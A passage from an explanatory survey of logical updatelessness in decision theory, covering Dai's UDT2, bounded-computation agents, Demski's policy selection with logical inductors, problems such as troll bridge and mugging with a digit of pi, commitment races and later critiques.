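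Nesov already accepted the updateless answer and was asking why knowledge from a calculator stops applying in the counterfactual case when knowledge from a proof seems to carry over. One commenter argued that there was no difference, because a person who checks a proof relies on a brain, which is another fallible calculator. The reply was that an agent must still use some reasoning procedure to think about how reliable its methods are, and that logic belongs to this level, where the agent simply runs the procedure.

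If the commenter is right, the agent should treat M's results the same way it treats X, and should pay when the digit of pi is even. But it can't treat all of M's results this way, because it needs some of them to compare its policies.

### Choosing a successor while M is still running

Dai's own proposal, UDT2, lets the agent act before M has finished. M runs continuously, improving its probabilities. At intervals the agent interrupts M and evaluates what would follow if S, on input X, turned into each possible program T at that moment. It then runs the T with the highest expected utility. One possible T amounts to letting M run for another period and then repeating the evaluation.

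In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first interruption comes before M has simulated the first player, and the first player can follow the second player's reasoning up to that point.

| Second player becomes | First player's best reply | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 |
| Copy the first player's move | Cooperate | 3 |

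The second player should rewrite itself as the program that copies. By the time it could finish the simulation, it would no longer contain the procedure that would exploit the result. The same method recommends one-boxing in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, and paying when the problem depends on a digit that M hasn't yet computed.

Nesov immediately responded that UDT2 is just UDT1 with outputs of the form "turn into T at time t". That is true of the options, but UDT1 doesn't specify when to stop M and choose among them. UDT2 makes this timing an explicit part of the theory but doesn't say what it should be. If the first interruption comes too late, M has already done the damaging simulation. If it comes too early, M's probabilities may be nonsense, and the agent may commit itself to a foolish program. The option to continue thinking doesn't remove this danger, because the agent has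 to use the same immature M to decide whether continuing is worthwhile. Dai acknowledged that it was unclear how to state the theory more precisely.

### Limiting the agent's computation

Another fix lets the agent keep track of its own running time. In the limited predictor problem, Omega simulates the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished by then, assumes it will take both boxes. The agent has to find a good reason to take one box and finish within N steps.

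If the agent has a halting oracle, the oracle does all the hard computation instantly. The agent can then prove that its own running time is short, and it takes one box as long as N is large enough.

An ordinary program may be unable to find the argument for stopping in time. Suppose N is a random number about 1,000 binary digits long. Omega's code has to contain N, so it is at least about 1,000 bits long, and any proof about the world has to include that code. Searching through all proofs of that length takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is roughly N, and the real proof is longer still, so the agent runs out of time before finding it.

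If N is huge but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can be short too. The agent can then search in stages, accounting for the time its search has taken so far. If the proof it needs has length L, the agent succeeds whenever N exceeds a certain function of L, which in one version grows as a double exponential. Unlike UDT1, this agent treats its running time as something it controls. It still needs a schedule for how long to search at each stage, and it succeeds only where returning the same answer earlier never makes the outcome worse.

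Each copy of an agent could also base its decision on what the weakest copy can compute. That would restore the cooperation in Dai's game, but the stronger player would have to know the weaker one's limit. A critic of such workarounds pointed out that instances of an agent may be working on quite different problems and have no reason to use equal amounts of computation. The critic would rather give all instances the same values and let them cooperate as unrelated agents would. Another participant asked how anyone knows that unrelated agents can cooperate so generally.

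### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017) gives the most fully developed repair. To make a decision with n steps of computing time, the agent first runs a logical inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n). It uses those early prices to choose a policy, a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and follows the policy.

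This resembles UDT1.1, with the later computation taking the place of the input. The agent can still use its later results. In rock-paper-scissors the policy can be to compute the opponent's move and beat it, and in Newcomb's problem it can be to take one box whatever the simulation shows. Demski had sketched the idea shortly before in *Predictable Exploration*, calling it a "hackish version of logical updatelessness".

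| Problem | What the agent comes to do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Takes the $10 | Occasional exploration of other policies |
| Mugging with a digit of pi | Pays | The early stage can't compute the digit |
| Agent simulates predictor | Takes one box | The predictor can follow the early stage |
| Planting flowers | Plants them | The early stage doesn't reveal that the agent exists |
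| Troll Bridge | Refuses to cross | Fails for every f that keeps growing |

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent's policy depends on the rule Omega uses. If Omega fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the best policy takes one box only slightly more than 95% of the time, which adds about $50 to the million on average. If Omega instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent always takes one box.

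In the flower example, a creator who wanted a gardener ran an agent's code only after checking that the agent would plant flowers. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but never existing would be worse. An agent that already knows it exists when it picks its policy has no reason to plant anything. If its axioms or sensory data reveal its existence from the start, no choice of f can hide it.

In the troll bridge problem, the agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if the agent crosses only as part of its random exploration. Suppose the inductor has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. A mature inductor's prices will reflect the proof, so the agent will cross only when it is exploring, and the troll will blow up the bridge. The claim is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent stops crossing except when it explores, although it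 could have crossed safely. A slower f only delays when the early stage finds this argument. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money favoured crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared.

Games between two such agents remain mostly unexplored. Demski thought they might settle near a policy of cooperating slightly more often than each expects the other to, but noted that this isn't an equilibrium, since each would gain by being a little less generous. The outcome could also change dramatically if the two agents used different functions f, and Dai's original game is between players with different amounts of computing power.

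### How early is early enough?

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls its method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent has to choose its policy after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before the inductor learns whatever the agent would be better off ignoring. A slower f makes the agent pay for easier digits of pi, but it also means the agent chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. Those early beliefs might be terrible, since a logical inductor guarantees nothing about its prices on any particular day.

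Richard Ngo asked whether an earlier stage could choose how the early stage should choose. Soto answered that extra levels give more protection from harmful knowledge but also let a sillier first stage decide. Soto thinks the general problem can't be solved, because having beliefs that are too chaotic just means having updated on too little, and knowing something harmful means having updated on too much. Finding the right point between them would require already knowing which information to use. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the start and deciding about them at once. Demski replied that the initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging.

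Demski's method helps clarify Drescher's complaint that UDT doesn't explain why the predictor's copy of S should vary with S. On Demski's account, there is no single correct version of the world program for the agent to find. A reasoner with little computing time sees the copy's output as varying with its own, while one with more time sees it as fixed. Neither view is the true one, though some stages of reasoning have more of the properties people expect from a sensible "what if".

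Dai's 2023 list of unsolved problems includes this one. Dai wrote that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work, and linked the difficulty to *commitment races*. In a commitment race, each agent has an incentive to commit before thinking about what the others will do, as the human who writes down $9 does, but two agents that both commit to demanding $9 get nothing. If agents can choose policies early in their own reasoning, they can race to commit ever earlier, when they understand the least.

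A participant in that discussion who works on infra-Bayesianism thought some advantage for stubborn players is unavoidable. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent following any sensible theory swerves against a rock that always goes straight. Two agents following the same ideal theory would have to treat each other symmetrically, so the rock does better against such an agent than another such agent does. The participant proposed agents that begin with ambitious demands and gradually lower them, but conceded that two sufficiently different agents of this kind could still end up defecting against each other. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

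In February 2024, Soto published a broader criticism, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Soto accepts that an agent that only wants to maximise expected value according to a given prior should be updateless. But in a complicated world the prior will leave out much, especially about other agents, and an agent that commits to it can't correct the mistake later. Soto therefore suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average, because they would be stuck with bad priors and would more often fail to coordinate. One reply was that updatelessness ought to prevent exactly these failures. It would if the agent's prior anticipated them, but a bounded reasoner is least likely to have that foresight at an early stage.

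The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 still face the choice. They update on what they learn, so an agent that became certain of its opponent's move would presumably no longer have a reason to cooperate.
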